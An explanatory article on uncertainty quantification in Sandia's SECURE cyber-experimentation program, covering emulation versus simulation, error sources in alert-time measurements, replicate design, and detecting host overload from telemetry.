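# Uncertainty quantification for cyber experiments in Sandia's SECURE program

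## The SECURE program and the uncertainties it set out to measure

SECURE was a three-year research program at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that mainly engineers nuclear weapons. The program, which ended in September 2021, studied cyber experiments, in which researchers build a contained copy of a computer network, release an attack inside it and measure the result, such as how long the defenders' software took to raise an alert or how many machines the intruder found. The team wanted a defensible estimate of how far off each measurement might be. Engineers call this work uncertainty quantification. Evaluators who count how often an AI system breaks into a test network now face the same problem.

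*Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), the program's final report, divides the work into three parts. One group built the artificial networks, a second studied the uncertainty in the results from those networks, and a third worked on adversarial optimization, the search for an attacker's best move and a defender's best response. Sandia funded SECURE as a "Grand Challenge" project through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, its fund for research of its own choosing.

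Slides from an October 2019 review, *SECURE LDRD Grand Challenge External Advisory Board Review #2* (Ammerlahn, 2019), describe a three-year project with fiscal 2020 as its second year, which puts the start in October 2018. Ammerlahn was the sponsoring director, Ali Pinar the principal investigator, and Zach Benz the first program manager. Thomas Tarman spoke for the emulation group and Laura Swiler for uncertainty quantification. The team list in *Rigorous Cyber Experimentation for Science of Security* (Pinar, 2021) has 21 names, not counting partners at Texas A&M, Georgia Tech and other universities. *Foundations of Rigorous Cyber Experimentation* (Stickland, Li, et al., 2021) reports on FORCE, a smaller companion project that studied how uncertain network conditions change the key measurements.

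An external advisory board reviewed the work from March 2019. It liked the plan and the team but asked for a clear definition of success, and doubted that the team knew enough about power grids to build scenarios that would answer meaningful questions. In response, the October 2019 slides list several risks, including that the uncertainty margins might be too wide to be practical. In that case, the team would find the source and improve it where possible, and otherwise accept that "proving wide margins is useful."

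### The nuclear model

The idea came from Sandia's nuclear weapons work. Sandia assesses the US stockpile without test explosions, largely by computation, and the agency in charge has been developing a formal procedure for this since 2001. Swiler (2010) outlines the procedure in *Uncertainty Quantification R&D with Applications to Nuclear Weapons*. Analysts choose a response of a component, such as its temperature, and a threshold it must not cross. They then run the simulation many times with varied inputs to get a distribution of results. The margin is the distance from the distribution to the threshold, the uncertainty is the width of the distribution, and a decision-maker wants the margin to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty. Swiler also distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is inherent randomness with enough data to assign probabilities, from epistemic uncertainty, which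 is a lack of knowledge that better information can reduce.

Pinar and Benz (2019), in *SECURE*, wanted the same for networks. One of their example questions was the probability that a message from the President reaches military units within a given number of seconds. Pinar (2021), in *SECURE*, outlined such a study of nuclear command, control and communications. Decisions this important need more than existing cybersecurity practice, which the 2016 federal research plan described as resting on "heuristic techniques, informal principles and models of presumed adversary behavior."

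Uncertainty quantification is hard to apply to networks, and Pinar and Benz explained why. Physicists trust the equations that a heat-flow code solves, but no equation describes how a particular workstation, router and alarm program behave together, so the only way to find out is to run them. The quantities are also discrete. A port (a numbered door through which a program accepts connections) is open or closed, and a router is present or absent. Responses can therefore jump. For example, an alarm that sounds at a fixed count of suspicious events stays silent one event below it. Many standard methods fill in the gaps between runs by assuming that a small change in input makes a small change in output, which is false where the response jumps. Each machine on the network also adds more unknowns.

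Pinar and Benz classify adversary behaviour as irreducible uncertainty. This fits badly with Swiler's scheme, in which irreducible uncertainty comes with enough data for a probability model, because nobody has such data for an attacker who has not yet acted. The weapons programs had another advantage over SECURE, since they could check their codes against a record of real test explosions up to 1992. SECURE had no such record for its power grid, and its team chose not to use real grid data so that the work would stay unclassified.

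### Emulation, simulation and equations

Most of SECURE's experiments ran on emulated networks made of virtual machines. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a complete computer, including its processor, memory, disk and network card. It runs an ordinary copy of Windows or Linux much as a physical computer would. One server can host many virtual machines, and virtual switches, which are also software, pass traffic among them. The resulting network can run on one server or a cluster, and researchers can start it, attack it, wipe it and start it again from the same state. Sandia uses a tool called minimega to run these networks and a second tool, SCORCH, to set up each run and collect the outputs.

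An emulation therefore runs real software in real time on imitation hardware. Its great advantage is that it reproduces the software's quirks, including undocumented ones. SECURE's emulated runs revealed undocumented behaviour in a common network-scanning tool, which the team then had to add to its mathematical model of the same scan. Emulation is slow, however, because three minutes of attack take three minutes to run. *SECURE Overview* (Pinar, 2021), the closing slides for the advisory board, reports that 400 runs in one study took about 18 hours. Another drawback is that the virtual machines share one set of physical processors and can interfere with each other.

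A simulation leaves out the real software too. Programs such as ns-3 keep a list of future events, such as a packet arriving at a machine. They process the earliest event, add any events that follow from it, and move the clock forward to the next. Nothing happens between events, so hours of network time may pass in seconds. But a simulated web server is a few rules about when replies go out, and any behaviour the programmer didn't include cannot appear in the results.

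The models that need the least computing are plain equations for the quantity of interest. In the study that needed 18 hours of emulation, the mathematical model took 0.4 seconds per run on an ordinary computer. That comparison excludes the labour of building the model. The same slides list among the lessons learned that such models take expertise and budget, and that they help only if they are accurate.

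Physical machines running real software are at the other extreme. They are the most realistic and the slowest to rearrange, and an attack on a live network risks breaking something people depend on. Experiments can also combine these categories. SECURE's power-grid studies connected emulated control computers to a simulated grid, and the same platform can include a real controller where the detail matters. Pinar said that results should not depend on the platform or the tools. This was a goal, and the team tested it by repeating experiments elsewhere.

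### Five sources of error in one alert time

In this example, an intruder's program probes the 24 field devices on an emulated control network in turn, looking for one that will accept a connection. Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, watches the traffic and raises an alert when it counts enough refused connections within a minute. The quantity of interest is the time from the first probe to the first alert. SECURE studied a network much like this one, but the figures below are invented for illustration.

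The first run gives 50 seconds and the second, with the same settings, gives 38. This run-to-run variability arises because the scan goes through the devices in random order, packets get lost, and small timing differences change the order in which the computers do things. More runs describe the spread better but do not shrink it. Much of this variability would also occur on a real network, and a defender who wants to know the chance of a late alert needs the full distribution of times, not just the average.

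Sampling error is the difference between the average of the completed runs and the average that infinitely many runs would give. If individual results have a standard deviation of 12 seconds, the average of N independent runs has a standard error of 12/√N seconds. That is about 3.8 seconds for ten runs and 0.4 seconds for a thousand, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Sampling error is the only one of the five errors that the team can reduce just by repeating the same experiment.

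Input uncertainty arises because nobody knows how fast a real intruder would probe or how many devices would refuse the connection. Running the experiment at many different settings shows how strongly the alert time depends on each input, but not which setting is right. The team needs outside information to determine that, such as a survey of the network or a record of past attacks. In its study of malware traffic, SECURE varied 12 uncertain inputs, including the number of infected machines, which it let range from none to all ten with equal probability. The spread of the final results depends on the ranges people choose for inputs like this one.

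An emulation artifact is a result that the testbed itself produces. The SECURE team found one in 2019, in a test network where traffic could take several routes through four routers. Two routes that should have performed alike did not. The team traced the difference to e1000, a standard emulated network card, which added inconsistent delays. With a different virtual card, virtio, the routes agreed. If the alert-time experiment used e1000, the card could shift the alert in run after run, and adding more runs would not remove the shift. Running the extra copies side by side on one server might even increase the error, because they would compete for its processors.

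The last uncertainty is model-form error, which comes from what the model leaves out or assumes. The SECURE scanning study assumed that normal traffic never produces the refused connections that Snort counts. On a real network where misconfigured machines try to connect to closed ports all day, the count would start higher, so the alert would come sooner or even with no intruder present. A related gap is the step from an alert to a detection. In their study of malware traffic, Pinar and colleagues note that someone must also recognise the alert as a sign of trouble, but they left that step out, so repeated runs of their emulation cannot measure how long an analyst takes.

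A standard piece of statistics, which the October 2019 slides use to motivate the program's sampling methods, shows how these errors combine. For an estimate of an average from N runs,

mean squared error = σ²/N + b²

where σ is the standard deviation of single runs and b is the bias, the fixed distance between what the experiment would give on endless repetition and the truth. Artifacts, model-form error and wrongly chosen inputs all feed b. Keep σ at 12 seconds and suppose that b is 8. With ten runs the typical error (the square root of the sum) is 8.9 seconds. With a thousand it is 8.0. Meanwhile the usual 95 percent confidence interval, which knows only about σ and N, has narrowed from about plus or minus 7.4 seconds to plus or minus 0.7. The experimenters now report a tight interval around a value that is eight seconds wrong.

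### Verification and validation

Repeating an experiment cannot expose a bias, so the SECURE team borrowed two other checks from computational engineering, verification and validation. As Pinar explains in his 2021 talk on rigorous experimentation, verification means checking that the computer solves the equations correctly, and validation means checking that the model is adequate for its intended use. An emulation has no equations to solve, so the team had to redefine verification. In the 2019 slides, it means checking whether each virtual machine behaves as if it were running alone, with all the resources it requests. The team tested this mainly by deliberately overloading the host computer and watching for the point where results changed.

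Validation compares a verified emulation with something closer to reality, ideally physical machines. The accuracy required depends on the question. An emulation that reproduces the average alert time but gets the slowest five percent wrong is adequate for some purposes and unusable for others. Large systems are harder to validate because nobody can build a physical copy of a whole utility's network for comparison. Tarman (2019), in *Rigorous processes for cybersecurity experimentation*, proposed direct comparison for small networks and, for larger ones, a check that discrepancies shrink as the team adds data and detail. This check provides weaker evidence, because a model can converge on the wrong value as detail is added if every version shares the same mistaken assumption.

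The two checks correspond roughly to the last two errors in the list, with verification looking for artifacts and validation for model-form error. The categories overlap, however. A faulty virtual network card is clearly an artifact, but the team's definitions place it under validation. Neither check found this problem. The uncertainty group discovered it after noticing that two sets of results that should have matched did not.

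Pinar's closing overview claims that "all experiments are verified; all models are validated," but the same slide deck calls the verification results for the malware-traffic study inconclusive and says that the team had "just scratched the surface on verification."

### One attack scenario and a seven-step workflow

The studies share one attack scenario, which combines the methods of a known hacking group, APT-3, with CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware presumed to have caused the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power system. Someone in a utility's office opens a malicious email. Malware on that computer opens a command-and-control channel to the attacker's server on the internet, and the intruder moves from the office network to an engineer's workstation in the control center. A scan from that workstation finds vulnerable remote terminal units, the devices that operate equipment at substations. CRASHOVERRIDE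 then runs on them, and customers lose power, which the team measured as lost electrical load on an artificial 2,000-node model of the Texas grid. The team ran experiments on the command-and-control channel, the scan and the effect on the grid. For other steps it took figures from published evaluations, the literature or expert judgment, and it used a Markov model to link the steps.

The scenario grew over the program, though less than planned. In early 2019 it had eight terminal units and an attacker who already knew where they were. The team planned to model the western US grid in the third year. The grid-damage studies in the final report still use the artificial Texas grid, with nine substations and 49 field devices in the scenario, and Pinar concedes in the closing slides that "scalability remains a challenge."

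From these studies the team drew a workflow of seven steps:

1. State a question that a number can answer. "How many alerts will our software raise in a 60-second window?" will do, and "Will it work efficiently?" will not.
2. Choose the approach, including the kind of model and the precision needed.
3. Build the model and verify its configuration.
4. Validate it against a more realistic model or an independent one, beginning with single attack steps and working up to the whole attack.
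5. Define the inputs, their ranges and the number of replicates (repeat runs at one setting), then run the experiment.
6. Analyse the results, and go back to step 3 if they differ from the benchmark by orders of magnitude.
7. Document everything, raw data included.

For step 5, the report gives a rule of thumb of at least ten sampled settings for every uncertain input. It does not specify how many replicates to run at each setting, since the right number depends on how much results vary between runs.

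Adversarial optimization was meant to put the resulting estimates to use. In one example, a defender places sensors on a network, and an attacker who can see the new layout takes the route least likely to trigger them. The optimization searches for the placement that minimizes the attacker's chance of avoiding detection on that route. With seven new sensors on a small test grid, the attacker's chance of causing a large power loss undetected fell from about 72 percent to 24 percent. The detection probabilities were notional, however, so the example demonstrates the method but provides little information about any real network. Because an optimizer treats its inputs as correct, an error in an estimated probability can lead it to place sensors in the wrong locations.

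### After September 2021

The team planned to continue its work under a new institute, SCIRE. The institute's name was not yet settled. One chapter of the final report calls it Sandia's Cyber security Institute for Rigorous Experimentation, while the closing slides use "Innovation and Rigorous Experimentation Institute." Its goals were to keep the SECURE team together, connect basic with applied research and bring in outside partners. The first workshop was scheduled for November 9 and 10, 2021.

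It is unclear whether SCIRE ever operated as an institute. Sandia National Laboratories' public page about emulation, which carries images from 2023, describes much the same work, including uncertainty quantification and the use of physical testbeds alongside virtual machines, but mentions neither SECURE nor SCIRE. This is weak evidence, because it is only one page and an institute inside a weapons laboratory may publicize little of its work. The page still offers open-source versions of minimega, Dakota and Pyomo, all of which SECURE used. Dakota chose the settings for many of the program's runs, and Pyomo is the modelling language used in its optimization work.

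## Running the same experiment many times

The experiment that SECURE repeated most often covers the attacker's scan of the substations from the engineer's workstation. In *Cyber Threat Modeling And Validation*, Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues (2019) wanted to know how fast the attacker finds vulnerable devices and how likely the defender is to have noticed by a given time. They said afterwards that their "simple" example was more complex than they had expected.

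The emulated network has eight substations with three field devices each. A router separates these 24 devices from the control center, and a machine running Snort monitors all traffic on the substation side. The scanning machine runs Nmap, a common open-source scanner, which requests a connection to each device on one port. The four vulnerable devices accept. Eight others send back a reset, the standard refusal, which makes them discoverable but safe. The remaining twelve are behind a firewall and don't respond. According to Pinar and colleagues, Snort raises an alert when it counts five or more resets within 60 seconds. It doesn't count accepted connections or missing responses, so the alert depends only on how soon the scan reaches five of the eight devices that send resets.

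The team ran the scan at two speeds. The fast scan probed six devices at a time with a 5-second delay, and the slow scan probed four at a time with a 10-second delay. Each speed had a fixed and a random version. In the fixed version, the scanner visited the devices in the same order every time and the network dropped no packets. In the random version, the order changed with every run and the network dropped 10 percent of packets, an assumed rate that represents interference from other traffic. If no reply came within half a second, the scanner tried once more before listing the device as inconclusive.

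*Cyber Threat Modeling & Validation* (Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,000 runs of the slow random version. *Dataset of Port Scanning Attacks on Emulation Testbed and Hardware-in-the-loop Testbed* (Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues) describes the public data, which include 1,000 Sandia emulation runs for each random version but only 100 for each fixed version.

### What a thousand runs showed

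The fast scan takes about 60 seconds and the slow one about 175. *Time Series Dimension Reduction for Surrogate Models of Port Scanning Cyber Emulations* (Acquesta, Swiler and Pinar, 2020) shows plots of a few of the fast random runs. In one, the first batch of six devices included two of the four vulnerable ones. In another, the attacker found no vulnerable devices until about a third of the way through, then found three at once.

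Neither run is unusual. If no packets are lost, a random batch of six out of 24 devices contains two of the four vulnerable ones about 22 percent of the time, and none of them 29 percent of the time. After twelve probes, halfway through the scan, the attacker has found an average of two vulnerable devices, with a standard deviation of 0.93. This variation comes from shuffling the order, so it would occur even on computers with perfectly repeatable timing. Over 1,000 runs, the standard error of that average is about 0.03 devices. The 95 percent intervals that the team drew around its average curves apply to the average, so a single new run will often fall well outside them.

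Most of this spread is gone by the end of the scan. The scanner misses a device only if both attempts fail, and Acquesta and her co-authors put the probability of that at 1 percent. Twelve devices should answer, so about 11 percent of runs should end with at least one of them on the inconclusive list. One of the plotted runs ended this way, with 7 safe devices and 13 inconclusive ones instead of 8 and 12.

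Pinar and colleagues used the emulation and a mathematical model of it to estimate the probability that alerts would detect each scan. The probability was 0.69 at 30 seconds for the fast scan and 0.70 at 61 seconds for the slow one, so the slow scan took about twice as long to reach a similar risk of detection. A proportion near 0.7 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 percentage points after 1,000 runs, 9 points after 100 and 28 points after ten.

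### Why unchanged settings give different results

Pinar and colleagues attribute the differences between replicates to the timing and order in which the computer starts its processes, and to differences in the state of the host and the virtual machines. The host assigns processors to virtual machines from moment to moment, depending on what else it is running, so a reply may leave a few milliseconds earlier or later than it did last time. This usually doesn't change the result, but it can when an event falls close to a threshold. A reply that arrives just after the half-second limit causes a second probe, and a fifth reset that comes 60.1 seconds after the first, instead of 59.9, raises no alert.

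State left over from the previous run can also change the result. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*, found that if Snort kept running between trials, resets from one trial could affect the timing of alerts in the next. Such runs are not independent, so the usual formula for the standard error does not hold. They therefore stopped Snort after every trial. They also note that minimega does not let experimenters control the seeds of the random number generators, so a particular shuffle cannot be replayed.

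These accidents of timing account for a tiny part of the spread in this experiment. Tarman and colleagues ran 100 replicates of each version. In the fixed versions, the number of devices found at any second did not vary, but the team recorded these counts only once a second, so a shift of a few milliseconds would rarely show. The alert times, which don't have this limitation, differed by milliseconds in the fast fixed version and by tens of seconds in the slow random version, roughly ten thousand times as much. Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues (2023), in *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*, later found the same pattern. Emulation and partly physical hardware agreed completely in the fixed versions and differed slightly in the random ones.

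Nearly all the run-to-run variability therefore comes from the shuffled order and the dropped packets, which the experimenters added deliberately. Real scans and networks can vary in the same ways, so this variability isn't an emulation artifact. But the width of the alert-time distribution depends partly on the assumed 10 percent loss, which is an uncertain input. Tarman and colleagues also ran the experiment with only one source of randomness at a time, which would show how much each contributes, but they left the results out of the paper for brevity. An overloaded host also adds variation, which the team studied separately.

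### Compressing a thousand curves

Each run produces a curve of the number of devices found over time, with one value per second. Acquesta and her co-authors asked whether a few patterns could describe all 1,000 curves, as a first step towards a surrogate, a formula that takes little compute and could stand in for the emulation. They used the random versions of both scans and left out the intrusion detection system.

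Their main tool was principal component analysis (PCA). For the slow scan, the data form a table with 1,000 rows, one per run, and 175 columns, one per second. PCA subtracts the average curve, then finds the pattern over time that accounts for the largest share of the variance between runs, then the pattern that accounts for the largest share of what is left, and so on. Each run is approximately the average curve plus some amount of each pattern. If six patterns are enough, each run can be described by six numbers instead of 175.

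PCA assumes continuous data, though, so a curve it rebuilds can include an impossible count, such as 2.6 devices. *XPCA* (Anderson-Bergman, 2018) adapts PCA to data that include whole numbers. The method treats each count as a hidden continuous value known only to lie in some interval, fits the patterns to those hidden values, and converts the result back to values within the range of the data.

For the vulnerable devices in the slow scan, six PCA components explained 96 percent of the variance, while six XPCA components explained only 75 percent. But XPCA rebuilt the curves more accurately, with an average error of 0.18 compared with 1.76 for PCA. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences, so an error of 1.76 is roughly equivalent to being off by one device for three seconds. The team did not expect XPCA to explain so little of the variance and did not say why it did.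 One possible reason is that XPCA measures variance on the hidden scale, where a second with little variation may count as much as a second with a lot.

Acquesta and her co-authors do not build a surrogate, but they conclude that XPCA is better suited to building one than PCA. XPCA's average error is lower in all twelve comparisons. With ten components, the fast-scan figures for vulnerable devices imply that XPCA rebuilt 999 of the 1,000 curves exactly. However, XPCA's largest error is higher than PCA's in seven of the twelve comparisons, which contradicts their statement that it is about half of PCA's. XPCA usually gets a curve exactly right, but its rare failures can be as bad as PCA's or worse. Those failures could matter more than the average for a surrogate meant to predict unusually late discoveries.

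### More settings or more repeats

Most SECURE studies also varied the inputs, so a fixed budget of runs had to cover both new settings and repeats of old ones. In *Design of Experiments for Cyber Experimentation*, Swiler, Stickland and Tarman trace replicates back to farm trials, in which several plots get the same fertilizer because yields differ between plots even when treated alike. A deterministic simulation needs no replicates, since the same inputs always give the same output. Emulations have many inputs, as simulations do, but their outputs can vary somewhat between identical runs, as crop yields do between plots. Swiler and colleagues observe that cyber researchers have said little about the best number of replicates.

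For the average over all plausible settings, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the experimenters draw N settings at random and run each one m times. Then

variance of the mean = input variance/N + replicate variance/(N × m)

Input variance is the variance between the true averages at different settings, and replicate variance is the variance between runs at the same setting. Repeating a run at the same setting resamples only the noise, while a run at a new setting resamples both the noise and the inputs.

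Suppose an experiment has 400 runs, an input variance of 9 and a replicate variance of 1. With 40 settings run ten times each, the variance of the mean is 9/40 + 1/400 = 0.2275. With 400 settings run once each, it is 9/400 + 1/400 = 0.025. The standard error falls from 0.48 to 0.16 with the same number of runs. Matching that lower standard error with ten replicates per setting would take 364 settings and 3,640 runs.

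One run per setting is still better when noise contributes more of the variance than the settings do. With the two variances swapped, the results are 0.0475 for the 40 settings and 0.025 for the 400. For a fixed total number of runs, adding replicates reduces the number of settings without reducing the noise term, which depends only on the total. The advantage shrinks or disappears if changing a setting takes a lot of time or money, for instance because the team has to rebuild the network each time.

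SECURE's malware-traffic study used the first design, with 40 settings and ten replicates of each. Pinar and colleagues explain that they wanted a mean value at every setting because a single run there is noisy. That aim is reasonable when the value at each setting matters, for example for comparison with another model, but the design is an inefficient way to estimate the overall average.

Replicates are still necessary when the question concerns a single setting, such as the chance that this Snort configuration catches this scan within 30 seconds. They are also the only direct way to separate the two variances. In the example above, 400 single runs would show a total variance of about 10, but not how much of it comes from the unknown inputs and how much from noise. Two replicates at each of 200 settings would show both parts and give a variance of the mean of 0.0475, still far below 0.2275.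 Experimenters also need enough replicates at the relevant settings to see the shape of the distribution if noise is greater at some settings than at others, or if the defender cares about the slowest alerts.

### How large is the variability?

The right number of replicates depends on how much results vary between runs, and Sandia researchers have given conflicting reports of this. In October 2019, *Uncertainty Quantification in Cyber Emulation*, by Swiler, Geraci and colleagues, including Jonathan Crussell, listed "large variation in performance across runs" among the difficulties of the field. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, reported the reverse for web-server tests. For most metrics, the standard deviation at a given configuration was almost zero, and sometimes exactly zero, so the researchers suggested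 that many repeats may be unnecessary.

An obvious explanation is the choice of metric. A web-server run reports averages over thousands of requests, which smooth out individual delays, while the scanning experiment times a single event, the first alert. The web-server figures allow a test of this. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019), in *Virtually the Same*, published average requests per second with 95 percent confidence intervals from ten runs per configuration. Converted to standard deviations of single runs, the results for virtual machines with the virtio network card are:

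| Link speed | Page size | Requests averaged in each run | Standard deviation between runs, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 500 bytes | up to 500,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1 MB | about 10,000 | 0.009% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 MB | about 640 | 0.7% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1 MB | about 53,000 | 10% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 16 MB | about 4,000 | 10% |

Averaging alone doesn't explain the spread, because it would make the spread shrink with the square root of the number of requests. The smallest pages have far more requests per run than the 16 MB pages on the same link, but more than twice the spread. For 1 MB pages, the faster link means five times as many requests and roughly a thousand times the spread.

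A bottleneck explains the tiny values better. At 113 one-megabyte pages per second, the traffic nearly fills a 1 Gbit/s link, so the link limits the speed and small delays inside the virtual machines hardly affect the total. On the 10 Gbit/s link, the same pages use only about half the capacity, so the delays have a noticeable effect. For the smallest pages, if request times were independent and varied by as much as their mean, the spread between runs would be about 0.14 percent. The measured spread is twelve times that, which suggests that something, perhaps the state of the host, speeds up or slows down whole runs, an effect that averaging within a run cannot remove.

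The scanning experiment also counts against the metric explanation. The first alert is a single event even in the fast fixed version, yet its timing varies by only milliseconds between runs. It varies by tens of seconds only in a version with a shuffled order and dropped packets. The web-server tests had no comparable randomness, since the client requested the same page over and over. The choice of metric matters somewhat, because random scans that differ widely halfway through mostly match in their final count. But most of the difference in results comes from what the experimenters allowed to vary. A web-server test with 10 percent packet loss would check this directly, but neither web-server paper reports one.

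For a new experiment, a pilot of ten runs is usually enough to tell which case applies. Ten runs give the standard deviation only to within a factor of about two, but that is precise enough because the values in the table differ by a factor of a thousand. A pilot this small can easily miss rare faults, though. With e1000, the virtual network card that caused problems in SECURE's routing test, some web-server runs stalled for 13 seconds or a multiple of that while the card reset itself, and the spread for small pages rose to about 18 percent. If one run in 50 stalled like this, a ten-run pilot would miss the fault about 82 percent of the time.

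## Overloading the host computer to find emulation faults

Running ten copies of a one-minute scan at once on one server cuts the time for 400 runs from nearly seven hours to 40 minutes. But with too many copies, the virtual machines have to wait for processor time, and the recorded alert times include that wait. In *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics*, Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) investigated how many copies a server could run before the results changed, and whether measurements taken during a run could identify the affected runs.

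In slides for a talk on the study, Thorpe and colleagues distinguish three things verification can check: whether events happen at the expected rate, whether network traffic contains the expected data, and whether the host has enough resources. They tested only the last.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Plan a series of experiments that puts more and more strain on the host, with the same total number of runs at each level.
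2. Set up the collection of telemetry (measurements of the host and the virtual machines) alongside the experiment's results.
3. Run the series, and keep raising the strain until the host is overloaded.
4. Compare the quantity of interest across the levels. If it changes drastically as the strain rises, the emulation is probably producing artifacts.

The team increased the load on the host computer by running more namespaces, which are isolated copies of the whole experiment. For the scan of the substations, each copy had 27 virtual machines, and the team ran 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 33 or 50 copies at once. At the top level, one server with 64 logical processor cores hosted 1,350 virtual machines. The team fixed the scanning order and turned off packet loss so that nearly all the remaining variation would come from the computer. Each level had about 400 runs. Of the 3,196 runs in the design,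 3,038 gave usable data, and the rest had corrupted or insufficient data. If those losses were concentrated in the levels with the most copies, the surviving runs understate the effect of overload.

The second scenario was a reduced version of the malware-traffic experiment, with four virtual machines per copy and up to 40 copies. Background traffic and malware together produced about four suspicious packets per second, and the quantities of interest were the numbers of Snort alerts after 1, 5, 10 and 16 seconds. Of the 1,200 runs, 200 at each of six levels, 1,187 were usable.

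The team polled the host every 10 seconds. It polled the virtual machines every second in the scanning study and every 5 seconds in the malware study. Polling itself uses processor time, and Thorpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling 10 to 1,000 times a second disturbed an emulation. They saw no sign of this at their slower rates. Heavier monitoring can slow experiments, however. Crussell and colleagues' web-server tests ran 5 to 13 percent faster when they stopped recording system calls and packets. A constant slowdown from polling would not show up in the Thorpe study, because the team also polled the single-copy runs.

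### Two ways to compare the results

The team took the runs with one copy as the correct result and used two statistics to compare the other levels with them.

Tukey's multiple comparison test checks every pair of levels for a difference in average. With n runs at each level, it calls two averages different if they are further apart than

q × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of runs within a level, estimated from all levels together, and q is a value from a standard table that grows with the number of levels. The larger q allows for the number of comparisons, since 28 pairs give many chances of a false alarm. For eight levels of 400 runs, q is about 4.3 at the usual 5 percent error rate, so the test detects a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. With only ten runs per level, the difference would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations.

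A statistically significant difference can therefore be too small to matter. In the fast fixed scan, alert times normally vary by milliseconds. If their standard deviation were 5 milliseconds, the test would detect a delay of about 1 millisecond, which no defender would care about. Crussell and colleagues similarly warn about large samples, using the example of a 0.1 percent change in packet delay. It is also a mistake to treat a non-significant result as proof that two levels are the same. Thorpe and colleagues ask in their closing discussion how close two distributions must be to count as the same, but don't set a figure. An experimenter could choose a tolerance in advance, such as half a second, and check whether the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it.

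*WiP* (Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues, 2022), an earlier, work-in-progress version of the paper, lists the assumptions of the Tukey test: results at each level follow a normal distribution, the spread is the same at every level, and the runs are independent. Overload violates the first two because it produces a wider distribution with a long tail. The team planned to try tests that don't assume normality.

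Independence is also doubtful, because copies that run at the same time share any disturbance to the server. The 400 runs at the top level came from 50 copies that each ran eight times. If the correlation between runs in the same batch of 50 were 0.1, those 400 runs would estimate the average about as precisely as 68 independent ones.

The second statistic, the Ratio of Acceptability, is the share of runs whose result falls within the middle 95 percent of the single-copy results. It can detect a change in spread even when the average stays the same, which Tukey's test cannot do because it compares averages. If the results are normally distributed and the standard deviation doubles, the ratio falls from 95 percent to 67 percent. But the ratio is insensitive to small shifts in the average; the shift of 0.21 standard deviations that Tukey's test detects would lower it only to about 94.5 percent.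 The definition also classifies 5 percent of the single-copy runs as invalid, even though the team treats those runs as the truth.

### Later and more scattered alerts

In the scanning study, the average alert time with up to ten copies did not differ significantly from the single-copy average. With 20, 33 and 50 copies, the alerts came significantly later on average, and at 50 the distribution was wider, with a longer tail. Thorpe and colleagues write in one place that the results deviate at 20 copies and in another that the clear point of overload is around 33. The team tested no number of copies between 10 and 20, so this server's limit could be anywhere in that range.

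This result suggests that the team could run ten copies of this scan at a time and collect data about ten times faster, without changing the average enough for the test to detect. An experimenter who cares about the slowest alerts would also need to compare the tails of the distributions.

The more ambitious goal was to identify bad runs from telemetry alone, so that an experimenter could find them without knowing how crowded the server was. Thorpe and colleagues call a measurement combined with a limit an "indicator". They tried four measurements:

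| Measurement | Limit for the scan | Limit for the malware traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen cycles: time a virtual machine spends waiting for a host processor | 0 | at most 1 |
| System load: number of processes demanding the host's processors, averaged over a minute | at most 64 | at most 14 |
| Throughput: average network traffic during the run | at least 250 KB/s | too little data |
| Interrupts per second | not tested | at most 2,250 |

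To score an indicator, the team discarded the runs that broke the limit and repeated both statistical comparisons on the rest. It also counted the good runs (those inside the acceptable range) it had discarded and the bad runs it had kept.

In the scanning study, all three filters brought the results closer to the single-copy distribution. Load and throughput worked better than stolen cycles. But each filter discarded many runs with acceptable alert times, especially from the crowded levels. The throughput filter discarded a larger share of the good runs than the load filter, which kept a larger share of the bad ones.

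The definitions of these measurements go some way towards explaining the mistakes. The throughput limit of 250 KB/s is the average of the single-copy runs. If those runs were spread evenly around their average, a limit placed there would discard half of them, although they are the standard for a good run. (The talk slides give the same limit in bits per second, an eightfold difference that anyone reusing it would have to resolve.)

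Load describes the whole server, so copies running at the same moment get almost the same reading, and the filter tends to keep or discard them together regardless of their individual alert times. Because load is a one-minute average, it also partly reflects the server's activity before a short run began.

### The malware scenario needed different limits

In the first attempt with malware traffic, the distributions looked about the same at every level, and no comparison was significant. This may be why Pinar called the verification of that study inconclusive in the program's closing slides.

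Thorpe and colleagues thought the experiment was too light to strain the server because each copy had four virtual machines instead of 27, and only one of them sent traffic. They tried adding copies, but their software could not run 50 or more because of the way Python handles network connections. So they halved the host's processing power to 32 cores, and the alert counts then deviated from the single-copy results at 20 and 40 copies. The experiment was therefore a successful test of the method, but it also means that the original server probably had enough capacity for the malware study at the levels the team first tried.

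A simple rule based on virtual machines per core would not have predicted these results. Ten copies of the scan put about 4.2 virtual machines on each core without causing a significant change, while 20 copies of the malware experiment caused one at only 2.5 per core. Most machines in the scan are field devices that do little except answer one connection request, whereas those in the malware experiment send or inspect traffic continuously.

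The limits on telemetry did not carry over either. A load limit of 32, the number of cores, had worked reasonably well for the scan, but the team got better results for malware traffic with a limit of 14. One possible reason for trouble at a load of less than half the number of cores is that the alert counts cover only 16 seconds, and a one-minute load average understates short bursts. Allowing one stolen cycle instead of none slightly improved the agreement with the baseline and discarded fewer good runs. Interrupts looked like a poor basis for a filter, because the typical value hardly changed with the number of copies and there were many outliers at every level.

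For the malware comparison, the team averaged the Tukey results over four quantities of interest, which can hide a difference that occurs at only one time. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.30, which looks like agreement even though the first is strong evidence of a difference.

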